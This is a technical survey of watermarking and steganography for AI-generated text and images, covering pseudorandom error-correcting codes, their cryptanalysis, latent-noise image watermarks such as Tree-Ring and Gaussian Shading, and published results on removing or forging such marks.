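Parity checks tolerate changed bits but not missing ones, which shift the rest of the codeword out of alignment. Christ and Gunn therefore spread each bit of the codeword over a long block of text bits, which is random except that its majority must equal the codeword bit. In a block of 10,000 coin flips, the more common value typically leads by about 80, so the majority often stays the same if some bits are deleted and a few others shift in from the neighbouring block. To decode, the detector cuts the text into equal blocks and takes the majority of each. The proof covers only random deletions and assumes that the embedding noise is independent and uniform. Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, object that this assumption contradicts decades of linguistics, since earlier words strongly influence later ones.

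Golowich and Moitra gave the first pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even when an adversary chooses them. Their code uses a large alphabet in which each symbol names a position in an underlying binary codeword, so losing one symbol does not change the positions that the others name. They assume that certain simple functions look random on random inputs even though each output depends on only about log *n* of the *n* input bits. They consider this weaker than Christ and Gunn's assumptions.

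The scheme requires high-entropy text. Its alphabet must grow with the level of security, and each token must carry, on average, a constant fraction of the maximum entropy the alphabet allows. With a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, that maximum is about 16.6 bits, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 bits per token. Alrabiah and colleagues estimate that typical text has about one bit per word. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating several consecutive tokens as one large symbol, but this raises the maximum entropy along with the text's actual entropy.

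*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to keep the binary alphabet and Christ and Gunn's original assumptions. The construction uses a known random procedure that reads through a string and, at each step, either moves to the next bit or copies the same bit again. If two strings differ by *k* insertions and deletions, their expanded versions differ in only about *k*<sup>2</sup> positions with reasonable probability. The encoder runs this procedure backwards on a codeword from a parity-check code. The decoder runs it forwards on the text it receives, and can then treat missing and inserted bits as flipped bits.

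Anyone can write codewords in this system, as in Christ and Gunn's. It also fits much longer messages into a codeword than earlier codes for edits. A binary codeword carries almost half a message bit per bit, and a codeword over a larger alphabet carries almost one message symbol per symbol. But the squared distance limits how many edits the system can handle. The share of edits it tolerates has to shrink as the codeword grows, though it can shrink slowly, so the result doesn't cover an editor who changes 5% of the words regardless of the text's length.

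### An attacker who has seen other marked texts

Christ and Gunn's proof assumes that the errors do not depend on earlier codewords, but a person trying to remove a watermark can study as many marked answers as they like. Alrabiah and colleagues retell an example in which a model marks its answers unless the prompt itself contains marked text. An attacker who knows nothing about the mark can't produce such a prompt, so the scheme passes the weaker definition. In practice, anyone could defeat it by pasting a marked answer back in as the next prompt.

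Alrabiah and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of the parity-check code does not have this weakness. An attacker may see earlier codewords, or even hold the public table for making them, and then change any bits they choose. The detector still finds the codeword as long as they change fewer than half of the bits. If the codeword must also carry one bit of information, the limit falls to one quarter. Codewords for 0 and for 1 both look random, so they differ in about half of their positions, and an attacker can construct a string that differs from each in only about a quarter.

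They also show how to convert any such code into an "ideal" one. An attacker against an ideal code may submit strings to the decoder as well, but still cannot tell the real system from an imaginary one that outputs truly random strings and recognises only strings close enough to those outputs. The conversion needs no further assumptions if the encoding key is secret. If the key is public, their proof treats a hash function as a truly random function. *Chosen Ciphertext Secure Pseudorandom Codes in the Standard Model* (Döttling, Joux and colleagues, 2026) avoids this idealisation.

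### Permuted puzzles

All the codes up to 2025 hid patterns that involved only about log *n* of a codeword's *n* positions, since errors would have destroyed larger patterns. This is a weakness because an attacker can search for such a small pattern in roughly *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> steps. That is more than any fixed power of *n*, but far fewer than the exponential number of steps that cryptographers prefer an attack to require.

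*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) avoids small patterns altogether. The construction starts from a Reed–Solomon code, in which the message determines a polynomial and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at *n* points. If the polynomial has *k* coefficients, any *k* correct values determine it, so the rest are redundant. To disguise the codeword, the encoder shuffles the positions, relabels the symbols at each position, and replaces a constant share of the symbols with random ones. The shuffle and the labels are secret and stay the same for every codeword. The decoder undoes both and then applies standard error correction.

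The security proof assumes that the disguised codewords look random, an assumption Christ, Golowich and colleagues call the permuted codes conjecture. They show that it follows from the permuted puzzles conjecture, which cryptographers had already used for private database searches. They also prove that for codes over small alphabets, a number of codewords proportional to log *n* looks random even to an observer with unlimited computing power. This is only modest evidence for the conjecture, because an actual attacker would see many more codewords. All three disguises are necessary in general. Without the relabelling or without the random errors, known algebraic attacks break Reed–Solomon codes. Without the shuffle, the relabelling of a binary code is only a fixed mask, which cancels out when an attacker adds two codewords.

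The construction relies on this newer assumption, but it plausibly resists attackers with much more computing power. It works over a binary alphabet and survives a constant share of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the attacker knows the secret key. Golowich and Moitra's code needed a large alphabet, and no earlier code survived an attacker who knew the key. The resulting watermark needs only a constant amount α of entropy per token, but the share of edits it is guaranteed to survive is roughly proportional to α<sup>7</sup>. Halving the entropy per token therefore cuts that share to about 1/128 of its value.

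The method does not give a public encoding key, because anyone who knew the shuffle and the labels could undo them. Döttling and colleagues looked for public-key codes in variants of the McEliece cryptosystem, a 1978 encryption method that also disguises an error-correcting code. Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi did the same in *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions* (2026), where they hid the code further by multiplying the public key by a sparse matrix.

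### How secure the codes are at realistic lengths

The proofs describe what happens as codewords grow without limit. Cryptographers usually want 128-bit security for a deployed system, meaning the best attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> operations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, tested whether the parity-check codes reach that level. For some practical settings, they found that an attacker could detect the watermark in about 2<sup>22</sup> operations, which takes a laptop well under a second. They confirmed their attacks on the language model DeepSeek and the image model Stable Diffusion.

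Better parameters and a corrected method of generating keys prevent the attacks that need the least computation. But because of an attack that removes the mark, codewords of up to 2<sup>17</sup> bits still provide less than 75 bits of security, and 128-bit security would require codewords of more than 2<sup>24</sup> bits. At 17 bits per token, one codeword of that length would take about a million tokens. Wang and colleagues put the longest output of current models at 32,768 tokens.

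All of these attacks start from the public table for making codewords, so they would not work in this form against a company that kept the table secret. Even then, a code with very small checks would be vulnerable, because an attacker can search for those checks using only marked outputs.

Wang and colleagues also built the text watermark, apparently for the first time, and found that it did not work. At settings that gave reasonable text, the tokens had too little entropy for the original decoder to detect the watermark, as the embedding rule predicts. In October 2026, the same group proposed a code for images in *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes*. It protects only the content of the hidden message and does not make codewords look random, which improves robustness but sacrifices undetectability.

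Liu and Sakzad similarly studied the permuted Reed–Solomon code and found that it has the same difficulty with predictable text. If a symbol takes up four bits of Llama's text, all four match the codeword less than 10% of the time. Under their model of the errors, the standard decoder can't recover even a two-symbol message at these noise levels, however long the text is.

The program can skip predictable bits and use only bits that match the codeword at least 70% of the time. For Llama, this leaves an average of 1.6 of the 15 bits in each token. But which bits qualify depends on the model's probabilities, which a detector without the prompt would have to guess.

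With this selection, and 10 to 20% additional noise from editing, an outsider could detect the watermark from between 2<sup>29</sup> and 2<sup>58</sup> answers of 300 words each. The lower figure is about 540 million answers under a single key, which few outsiders could collect, and the work grows with the square of the number of answers. Even so, this falls far short of the 2<sup>128</sup> standard. To reach it, an answer would need about 1,000 to 1,600 words from GPT-2, or 3,500 to 4,400 from Llama-2-7B. These lengths are lower bounds, because they are based on only one kind of attack and a better one may exist. The attack does not refute the permuted codes conjecture, since the work it requires still grows faster than any polynomial in the codeword's length.

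### Why ordinary cryptography is not enough

The 2023 watermark needs only a pseudorandom function, while the robust ones need assumptions about specific problems in coding theory. Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) give a reason for this in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*.

If errors are rare, a pseudorandom function is enough. The encoder writes a random string *r*, followed by the keyed function's output on *r*, and repeats this for many different strings. The decoder looks for one pair that still matches. Suppose each part is 128 bits long. If one bit in a thousand is wrong, 77% of the pairs survive. If 5% of the bits are wrong, only about one pair in 500,000 survives, so the codeword would need more than 100 million bits.

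Garg and colleagues prove that no "black-box" construction, meaning one that uses a cryptographic tool only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, can survive a constant rate of random errors, however small. This holds for nearly all the standard tools, including public-key encryption. The encoder and decoder benefit from a shared secret function only if both apply it to the same input, and the decoder has to work out that input from a string with errors. If only a few inputs are likely, the key could include the function's values for them, and the function would be unnecessary. If many inputs are possible, the errors scatter the decoder's choice so widely that it almost never matches an input the encoder used. *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles* (2025) independently reaches a similar conclusion for binary codes.

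The theorem means that a robust, undetectable watermark can't get its security from a standard component such as AES the way Aaronson's scheme can. Robust codes can still be built from learning parity with noise, because noisy codewords are part of that problem itself.

### How much change any scheme can survive

There is also a limit that no assumption can lift. If someone replaces every bit of a codeword with a coin flip, about half of the bits change, and the result is a random string with no connection to the codeword. A sound detector must reject it. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, turn this observation into a theorem. For an alphabet of *q* symbols, no sound scheme can reliably survive changes to more than a share

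1 − 1/*q*

of the symbols, because a randomly drawn replacement is the same as the original symbol with probability 1/*q*. For bits the limit is one half.

The theorem holds even if the detector has the prompt and unlimited computing power. Allowing more false alarms hardly helps, because a detector allowed to flag a share *c* of random strings still misses close to a share 1 − *c* of the texts changed by more than the limit. Francati and colleagues also show that simple codes come arbitrarily close to the limit, so Christ and Gunn's guarantee for any error rate below one half is the best possible for independent errors.

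With a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, the formula would allow changes to 99.999% of the tokens in a text. That figure applies only if every token is equally likely, as in a random codeword. In real text, the embedding noise uses up most of the allowance. If each bit has probability 0.1 of being 1, the text agrees with the codeword in 60% of places, and an attacker who knew the codeword could change one bit in ten to reduce the agreement to the 50% expected by chance. If the probability is 0.01, changing one bit in a hundred is enough. An attacker without the key does not know which bits to change, and random changes do much less damage.

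## Images: hiding the signal in the starting noise

In text, predictable words cause errors in a codeword before anyone edits the text. Diffusion models, which generate many AI pictures, avoid this problem. They start every picture from thousands of random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the prompt. An operator can therefore write a whole codeword into the signs of these numbers without error. Errors arise later, when a detector works out the starting numbers from the finished picture.

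### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model with public weights that many watermarking researchers use, makes 512 × 512 pixel pictures. Its starting array, the latent, contains 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A neural network guided by the prompt then estimates the noise in the array, and the program removes part of it. After about 50 such steps, a decoder turns the cleaned array into pixels. The sampling methods these watermarks use add no randomness after the first array, so the same starting latent, prompt and settings always give the same picture.

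The operator thus has a perfect sampler for latents and, by running the model on them, for pictures. But the operator has no usable formula for the probability of a finished picture, which would require adding up the probabilities of all the latents that lead to it. A watermark does not need this formula because it works on the latents, whose distribution is simple and known.

A photograph has no randomly drawn latent and no known sampler, so watermarking it means changing the file. Adding a watermark to a generated image after it is finished also changes the file. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, point out that one can always distinguish a fixed image from a modified version of it. A watermark added in either way could be undetectable only under extra assumptions about how images are distributed.

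### Tree-Ring: a fixed pattern in the noise

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) was the first to put the signal in the latent. Its detector recovers the latent by running the diffusion process backwards. Consecutive steps change the array in similar ways, so the detector can use the network's noise estimate at one step to work out roughly what the previous step removed, and add it back. The detector uses an empty prompt, since people rarely pass on the prompt with a picture. The recovered latent is approximate, but close enough to show a pattern.

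Tree-Ring puts its pattern in the Fourier transform of the latent, which describes the array as a sum of waves. The program replaces the values for the longest waves, which lie in a disc at the centre of the transform, with a fixed key. In the main version, the key consists of concentric rings, each with a constant value. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform, which leaves the rings unchanged. After a 75-degree rotation, the ring version scored 0.935 at separating marked from unmarked pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A version with random values in place of rings scored 0.486.

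The ring version detected 69% of marked pictures at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over unedited pictures and six kinds of editing. RivaGAN, the best of three marks that change the finished picture, detected 45%.

Tree-Ring gets this robustness by giving up the exact distribution. Ordinary noise practically never contains rings of constant value, so even a single latent with such rings is recognisable. A key of random values looks more like ordinary noise, but every picture still carries the same values. Wang, Sun and colleagues note in *Reject and Report* (2026) that someone can average many marked pictures to extract a pattern the pictures share. Tree-Ring also offers few distinguishable keys, according to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), so it is poorly suited to giving every user a different mark.

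### Gaussian Shading: exact for one picture

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) preserves the bell-curve distribution of the starting noise. The program copies a 256-bit message, such as a user's number, 64 times to fill the 16,384 places in the latent. It encrypts the copies with a stream cipher, which combines them with a long pseudorandom string so that the bits look like fair coin flips. Each bit then sets the sign of one number in the latent, as in the method Chen and colleagues used for hidden messages. To read the message, the detector recovers the latent, decrypts the signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit.

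More copies make the message shorter but easier to recover. The table's last column averages over nine kinds of processing, including strong JPEG compression, blurring, cropping and resizing.

| Message length | Copies of each bit | Bits correct, unprocessed | Bits correct, processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bits | 4 | 94.1% | 73.0% |
| 1,024 bits | 16 | 99.9% | 87.7% |
| 256 bits | 64 | 99.99% | 97.2% |
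| 64 bits | 256 | 100% | 99.5% |

The first row also gives a rough estimate of how often the detector gets individual signs wrong. If errors are independent, a vote among four copies is right 94.1% of the time when about 15% of the signs are wrong. For processed pictures, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 34%.

Yang and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish a marked picture from an unmarked one, because such a test could also distinguish the cipher's output from random bits. The proof covers only one picture. If the operator reuses the cipher string and message, the next latent has the same 16,384 signs, and only the sizes of its numbers change.

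Anyone who can run a similar model backwards can notice this repetition. The signs of two ordinary latents agree in 8,192 places, give or take 64. If the observer gets 15% of the signs wrong in each picture, two latents with identical signs will still seem to agree in about 12,200 places. The repetition can even be visible. When Gunn and colleagues asked for a rose breaking through a cube of ice, the flower was in the same place in every marked picture.

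Using a new cipher string for every picture would prevent this, but the detector would then have to search all the strings used so far for the right one. In *Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same team acknowledges that its original scheme needs a unique key for each image and that these keys are hard to manage. Gunn and colleagues noticed from the published code that the original quality tests had apparently used a new key for every picture, so those tests could not have revealed the repetition.

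### A fresh codeword in every latent

Gunn and colleagues solve the problem with a pseudorandom code. To make a picture, their program does the following:

1. It generates a fresh codeword of 16,384 signs.
2. It draws 16,384 ordinary numbers from the bell curve.
3. It keeps the size of each number and takes the sign from the codeword.
4. It runs the image model on the result as usual.

For example, if the first four numbers are 0.8, −1.3, −0.2 and 2.1, and the codeword begins with minus, minus, plus, plus, the latent begins with −0.8, −1.3, 0.2 and 2.1.

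Each number in an ordinary latent comes from a symmetrical bell curve, so its sign is a fair coin flip, independent of its size. Choosing the signs truly at random would therefore give exactly the usual distribution of latents. Taking the signs from a codeword gives a latent that is computationally indistinguishable from an ordinary one, so the picture made from it is also computationally indistinguishable from an unmarked picture. As with text, an observer who could tell marked output from unmarked could use that ability to break the code's pseudorandomness. Each picture gets a new codeword, and many codewords together still look random, so the argument holds for any feasible number of pictures and prompts.

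The detector recovers the latent and tests whether its signs satisfy the key's secret parity checks. It gives more weight to values far from zero, because a small error can flip the sign of 0.1 but not that of 2. With the default setting for the expected error, the probability that the original number was positive is 85% if the recovered value is 2, but only 52% if it is 0.1.

Gunn and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms. For any given picture made independently of the key, the chance that the detector flags it is at most a rate the operator chooses. The proof makes no assumption about how the recovery errors behave. But the limit applies to the average over keys, so a particular key can have a higher false-alarm rate. Dao and colleagues explain why in their study of false-positive rates, which also covers image watermarks.

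### Tests of quality, detection and message length

Gunn and colleagues compared the schemes using a standard measure called FID. A neural network summarises two collections of pictures, and FID is the distance between the summaries. Lower values mean more similar collections. Even unmarked pictures score above zero, partly because any two finite collections differ. StegaStamp is a mark added to pictures after they are generated.

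| Scheme | Distance from real photographs | Distance from unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 76.4 | 63.5 |
| Gunn and colleagues | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| Tree-Ring | 77.3 | 68.7 |
| Gaussian Shading, one key | 77.9 | 69.9 |
| StegaStamp | 79.9 | 66.9 |

The standard errors are around 0.1 to 0.4, so the new scheme's scores are consistent with no change. Its scores on two other measures, one for how well the pictures match their prompts and one for their variety and clarity, were also within the margin of error.

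They then trained a neural network to recognise the mark without the key, using 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. For every other scheme, the network classified new pictures perfectly. For theirs, it memorised the training pictures but was right only 50% of the time on new ones, the same as guessing.

With the key, the detector found the mark in every unprocessed picture at a false-positive rate of 1%. Compressing the pictures to JPEG quality 20, which visibly blurred them, lowered detection to 94%. The mark can also carry a message. The decoder was slightly less robust than the detector, but it reliably recovered 512 bits even from moderately processed pictures, and up to 2,500 bits from unprocessed ones. That is enough for a timestamp, a user number and a digital signature.

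### Robustness against secrecy

These experiments mostly used parity checks on three positions. Gunn and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee undetectability against a determined observer, who can search for the secret checks by brute force. For a latent of *n* numbers and checks on *t* positions, the search takes about *n*<sup>*t*−1</sup> steps. Here that is roughly 2<sup>28</sup>, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. Later cryptanalysis of the code reduced the work further for some practical settings. The neural network's failure is therefore weak evidence of secrecy, because it shows only that one general-purpose learner missed a pattern that a targeted search would find.

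Gunn and colleagues recommend checks on seven positions for cryptographic undetectability, which would lengthen the search to about 2<sup>84</sup> steps. But longer checks tolerate fewer errors. Their code provides nearly 16,000 checks in a latent of this size. The next table shows estimates of how far the number of passed checks exceeds the average for unmarked pictures, in standard deviations. The estimates assume that the checks are independent and that the detector ignores the sizes of the numbers. The detector's default setting implies the 28% error rate in the second row.

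| Signs recovered wrongly | Checks on 3 positions | Checks on 7 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 39 | 9 |
| 28% | 9 | 0.3 |

Seven-position checks should thus work on clean pictures and fail on heavily processed ones. In the experiments, the detector did still work with seven positions on unperturbed pictures. An operator who only wants to preserve quality can reasonably choose short checks, but they are not suitable for hiding a message from a warden. Gunn and colleagues say that their scheme in its current form should not be used for steganography.

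In *Gaussian Shading++*, Yang and colleagues report another weakness of Gunn and colleagues' mark. Detection degrades significantly when the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, differs between generation and recovery. Many services let users adjust this scale, and the detector does not know which value they chose. To address this, Yang and colleagues divide the latent in half. One half carries a pseudorandom codeword that contains a fresh random seed. The other half carries many copies of the message, encrypted with a string derived from that seed and a fixed secret key. The detector decodes the seed first and then reads the message by a weighted vote. The two halves together look random even over many pictures, provided that the code and the cipher are secure and a hash function is treated as truly random.

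In *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang and colleagues instead give up part of the secrecy, hiding the message but not the mark. They place the signal only where the latent's numbers are large, because the signs of those numbers are the most likely to survive. They report better detection than Gunn and colleagues' scheme and Gaussian Shading under all 56 kinds of processing they tried, with a false-positive rate below one in 100,000. Hiding the message may be enough for an operator who only wants to keep user numbers from outsiders.

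### An unused channel in the sizes

Gunn and colleagues' scheme does not use the sizes of the latent's numbers. *Reject and Report* uses them to store a short summary of what the picture shows, so that a detector can later identify a mark that someone has moved to a different picture.

The summary depends on the picture, and the picture depends on the latent, so the program has to generate the picture twice. It first makes a draft with the marked signs and pseudorandom sizes, and computes the summary from it. It then encodes the summary with an error-correcting code and masks the bits so that they look random. Each bit determines whether the program keeps a size or swaps it for its mirror image in the distribution. For example, a size larger than 30% of all sizes becomes one larger than 70%. Swapping preserves the distribution because the 30th percentile is as likely as the 70th.

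Wang, Sun and colleagues prove that the scheme is undetectable if the mark in the signs is undetectable. Their detector accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures at a false-positive rate of one in a million. The scheme requires a second run of the image model for every picture.

### Hidden messages in pictures and speech

Steganography through the latent works the same way, but the receiver needs every bit of the message. Chen and colleagues tested it on small cartoon images. With a variational autoencoder, the receiver has to estimate the latent. It recovered 97.3% of the message correctly at 1 bit per latent number, but only 66.9% at 4 bits, because the slices of the bell curve become narrower and small errors cross their edges. With Glow, a reversible model, accuracy stayed above 99% at every rate from 1 to 4 bits.

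Two neural networks built to detect hidden messages were wrong about half the time on both models, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues also tested them on pictures whose hidden bits had twice as many 1s as 0s. The networks' error rates then fell to 15% and 10%, so they could detect a distortion of the latent.

Speech can instead be treated like text. WaveNet builds a sound wave one sample at a time, 16,000 per second, and computes the probability of every possible next value. Chen and colleagues used arithmetic coding to hide up to 0.5 bits in each sample, or 8,000 bits per second. The receiver runs speech recognition on the recording, feeds the resulting sentence to the same model and recomputes the probabilities. Detectors were wrong about half the time on these recordings, but almost never on recordings with messages in their least significant bits. The recordings were uncompressed.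 Lossy compression such as MP3 would change the samples and make the receiver's probabilities wrong for everything that follows.

Gunn and colleagues' proof of undetectability covers any generator that turns random numbers drawn from a bell curve into an output, so it would also apply to speech or video from a diffusion model. A detector would still need a way to recover those numbers from the output. For video, the detector would have to work after compression, cutting and changes of frame rate, and the proof does not show whether it could.

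### Pictures written in tokens

Some image models generate a picture one token at a time, as a language model generates text. An encoder divides pictures into patches and assigns each patch a token from a fixed vocabulary. The model generates a grid of tokens, say 32 by 32, and a decoder turns the grid into pixels. At each step the operator has the explicit distribution of the next token, so the watermarks and hidden-message schemes for text apply directly, and their proofs about the output distribution still hold.

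Detection is harder than in text because a picture file contains pixels instead of tokens. The detector has to encode the pixels back into tokens, and the encoder does not exactly reverse the decoder. A patch generated from the token for one shade of sky can be encoded as the token for a neighbouring shade, even if nobody has edited the file. JPEG compression or resizing would change more tokens.

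Token errors are especially damaging to schemes that compute their random numbers from the preceding tokens. Suppose that 70% of the tokens come back unchanged, independently of each other. With a window of four tokens, a score can be recomputed correctly only if the current token and the four before it are all unchanged, which would happen 17% of the time. The much longer seed in Christ and colleagues' 2023 scheme would almost never be recovered intact. A pseudorandom code would work better, though predictable patches would add embedding noise, as predictable words do in text. An exact decoder for hidden messages would fail at the first wrong token unless the sender transmitted the tokens themselves or checked beforehand that the picture encoded correctly.

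### Text and pictures side by side

| | Text | Diffusion picture | Picture in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for a signal | Depends on the prompt and the answer | 16,384 signs in a 512 × 512 picture | Depends on the model's certainty |
| What the detector reads | The tokens, almost exactly | An estimate of the latent | An estimate of the tokens |
| Codeword bits wrong before any processing | 39% for GPT-2, 45% for Llama-2-7B | About 15% | Embedding noise plus encoding errors |
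| Model needed for detection | Usually none | The same image model or a similar one | The image encoder |
| Effect of saving and uploading | Usually none | Some signs change | Some tokens change |

A hundred tokens of text contain between 26 and 360 bits of randomness at the entropy rates Yang, Li and Holtzman measured for language models. The latent contains far more, whatever the prompt. But a detector can use this randomness only if the picture preserves it. If a prompt for a plain white square gave the same picture from every latent, no detector could recover the signs, and an undetectable mark would be impossible for the same reason as in a one-word answer.

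The difference in error rates explains why pseudorandom codes have worked in images but not yet in ordinary text. With three-position checks, a detector needs about 140 checks to reach four standard deviations when 15% of the bits are wrong, and an image latent supplies nearly 16,000. At the noise rates that Liu and Sakzad measured, the detector needs about 160,000 checks for GPT-2 and 9 million for Llama-2-7B.

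An outsider can usually recover more of the hidden randomness from an image than from a text. Someone reading a text sees the tokens but usually cannot work out the random numbers that selected them, because that requires the probabilities and therefore the prompt. Anyone with a similar image model can estimate a picture's latent without the prompt or the key. The secrecy of an image mark therefore depends entirely on whether the latent's signs look random, and an outsider who recovers those signs can try to copy them.

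Detecting an image watermark also requires running a diffusion model backwards for dozens of steps, so the operator must keep the old model or a close relative for as long as people might want to check its pictures. A text detector of the kind Aaronson designed needs only the key and a way to split the text into tokens, so it can still work after the model is gone. The image generation method must also be reversible, which excludes samplers that add fresh noise along the way. The exact number of steps matters less. In Yang and colleagues' tests of Gaussian Shading, the detector read at least 99.9% of the bits correctly for every combination of 10 to 100 generation steps and 10 to 100 recovery steps.

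Copying and pasting text leaves its tokens unchanged, but websites routinely compress and shrink uploaded images. The watermark tolerates much of this because small changes to many pixels alter relatively few signs. Cropping and rotation, however, move the content relative to the positions in the codeword, much as deleting a word does in text. Tree-Ring's rings were designed to withstand rotation. Gunn and colleagues tested ten kinds of attack but not rotation or cropping, so their results do not establish how well their watermark survives either.

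*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) covers text and images in one framework. It assumes the model has a procedure for recovering a noisy copy of the random bits used to generate an output, even after small changes to the output, as long as the prompt leaves enough entropy. Any generator with such a procedure can use the same watermark.

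In this framework, a classifier gives each output a label, such as its topic, and the operator can issue detection keys that work only for certain labels. For example, a conference could give each area chair a key for papers in one field. That chair could not distinguish marked outputs in other fields from unmarked ones, so undetectability also depends on which key someone holds. The classifier has to give the same label to different outputs for one prompt, and the label has to survive small edits. Both conditions are hard to meet for a picture that several topics could describe.

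### Random damage and deliberate damage

Compression and blurring damage a mark incidentally. In *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate removal, for both Gaussian Shading and Gunn and colleagues' scheme. In some settings, their attack removed the mark with up to 15 times less distortion of the latent than random noise needed. The attacker did not need the key or have to break the code's pseudorandomness.

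Undetectability therefore does not guarantee that a mark resists deliberate removal. It limits what an observer can learn by comparing marked pictures with unmarked ones, while resistance to removal depends on how much a picture has to change before the detector misses the mark. A mark that survives compression and random noise may still fail against a deliberate attack. Lee and colleagues also give a defence and prove that, under certain conditions on the code, no efficient attacker who alters the latent can do better than adding random noise, though enough noise still removes the mark.

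## Removal, forgery and public checking

The sampler argument shows that a "provably secure" watermark escapes notice, but not that it resists removal or forgery. Someone who wants to remove a mark can change the text after the model has written it, and someone who wants to forge one can start from text that already carries it.

### Why an undetectable mark is always removable

Christ and colleagues proved in 2023 that no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable. Their proof assumes that a user can fix how the model's reply begins. Such a user can build an answer one token at a time, taking only the first new token from each reply.

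The first new token of a reply cannot carry an undetectable mark. An observer could request that token thousands of times and compare its frequencies with the unmarked model's, so the two have to match almost exactly. If a user builds an answer by requesting one token at a time and adding each to the next prompt, the result is therefore practically an ordinary draw from the unmarked model, and a sound detector must not flag it.

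Every request must include all the text so far, so the cost grows with the square of the length. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, an 8,000-token answer would have cost about $960 instead of $0.48. Christ and colleagues concluded that the method was probably impractical for texts of reasonable size. At the same prices, though, a 500-token answer would have cost less than $4.

Many chat services do not let users set the opening of a reply. Users can ask for a particular opening in the prompt, but the model may then continue differently. A watermark meant to work for every model must still work for one that follows such requests exactly.

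The proof does not cover marks that are only distribution-preserving. Aaronson's scheme uses a key to compute its random numbers from the last few tokens, whether the model or the user supplied them, so an answer built one token at a time can still carry the mark.

### Wandering among good answers

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, reached a broader negative result, which also covers detectable marks. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can do two things:

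- judge how good an answer to the prompt is, up to the quality of the model's own answers
- make small random changes that preserve quality with at least some fixed probability, and that can eventually lead from any good answer to any other

The attacker has to preserve the text's quality but not its meaning. A student hiding the use of AI, for example, could submit a different essay that would get the same grade. The attacker in the proof makes a series of small changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the text is close to a random draw from all the good answers, whichever one the attacker started from. The changes don't depend on the key either, so the final text is independent of it. A detector that often flagged such texts would also flag innocent ones.

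The number of attempts depends on how quickly the changes make the text independent of its starting point, and on how often a change preserves quality. In the simplest version of the theorem, the assumptions only have to hold for answers of at least median quality, so the proof guarantees success only about half the time, or about 45% with a false-positive rate of 10%. If the assumptions hold for nearly all answers, the guarantee rises to nearly 90%, the maximum possible at that false-positive rate.

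The theorem applies even if the detector has the prompt and a secret key. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker has no other good answer to switch to. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an answer can't carry a watermark, because a watermark needs many good answers so that the key can single out a small share of them.

This reply shows that many good answers must exist, but not that small changes connect them. For example, two good proofs of a theorem may use different methods, and it may be impossible to change one into the other a few words at a time while keeping every intermediate version a good proof.

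### Testing the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on 200-token news passages written by Llama-2-7B, using a weaker model, T5-XL, to make the changes. T5-XL could not have written passages of the same quality itself. In a separate test with 40 samples, GPT-4 always strongly preferred Llama's text to T5's.

The attack lowered the average detection score from 6.2 standard deviations to 1.6 for green lists, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the fixed-list scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals on average. These results show that a weaker model can make the changes. They are less convincing evidence that a weaker model can judge them, because the attack checked quality with GPT-3.5 as well as a small open model, and GPT-3.5 was probably stronger than the model that wrote the passages.

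The attack also lowered the quality of the text in places. One essay began with the claim that beginners are more likely than experts to make important contributions, and the attack changed this to "the beginner is king". The same general method removed two kinds of image watermark with slight losses of quality, but in that case the model making the changes was not much weaker than the one that had generated the images.

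In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions with texts from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked other models which answer the result came from. The models identified the correct original in all 4,555 tests.

Judging quality was also difficult. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected human opinions on 795 altered texts, and the best automatic judge scored only 77% on F1, a measure that counts both false positives and false negatives. Attacks guided by an automatic judge removed the mark 26% of the time, but the success rate dropped to about 10% when people checked whether the quality had survived.

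These results mean that the theorem does not guarantee success for an attacker who makes a realistic number of changes, but they do not show that the marks are hard to remove in general. A text can lose its mark while still being clearly based on the original, as a translation does. All three schemes in the test favour certain tokens, as green lists do, so the figures don't cover distribution-preserving marks. Harel-Canada and colleagues also assumed an attacker much less capable than the watermarked model, because anyone with an equally good unmarked model could use it to answer the prompt.

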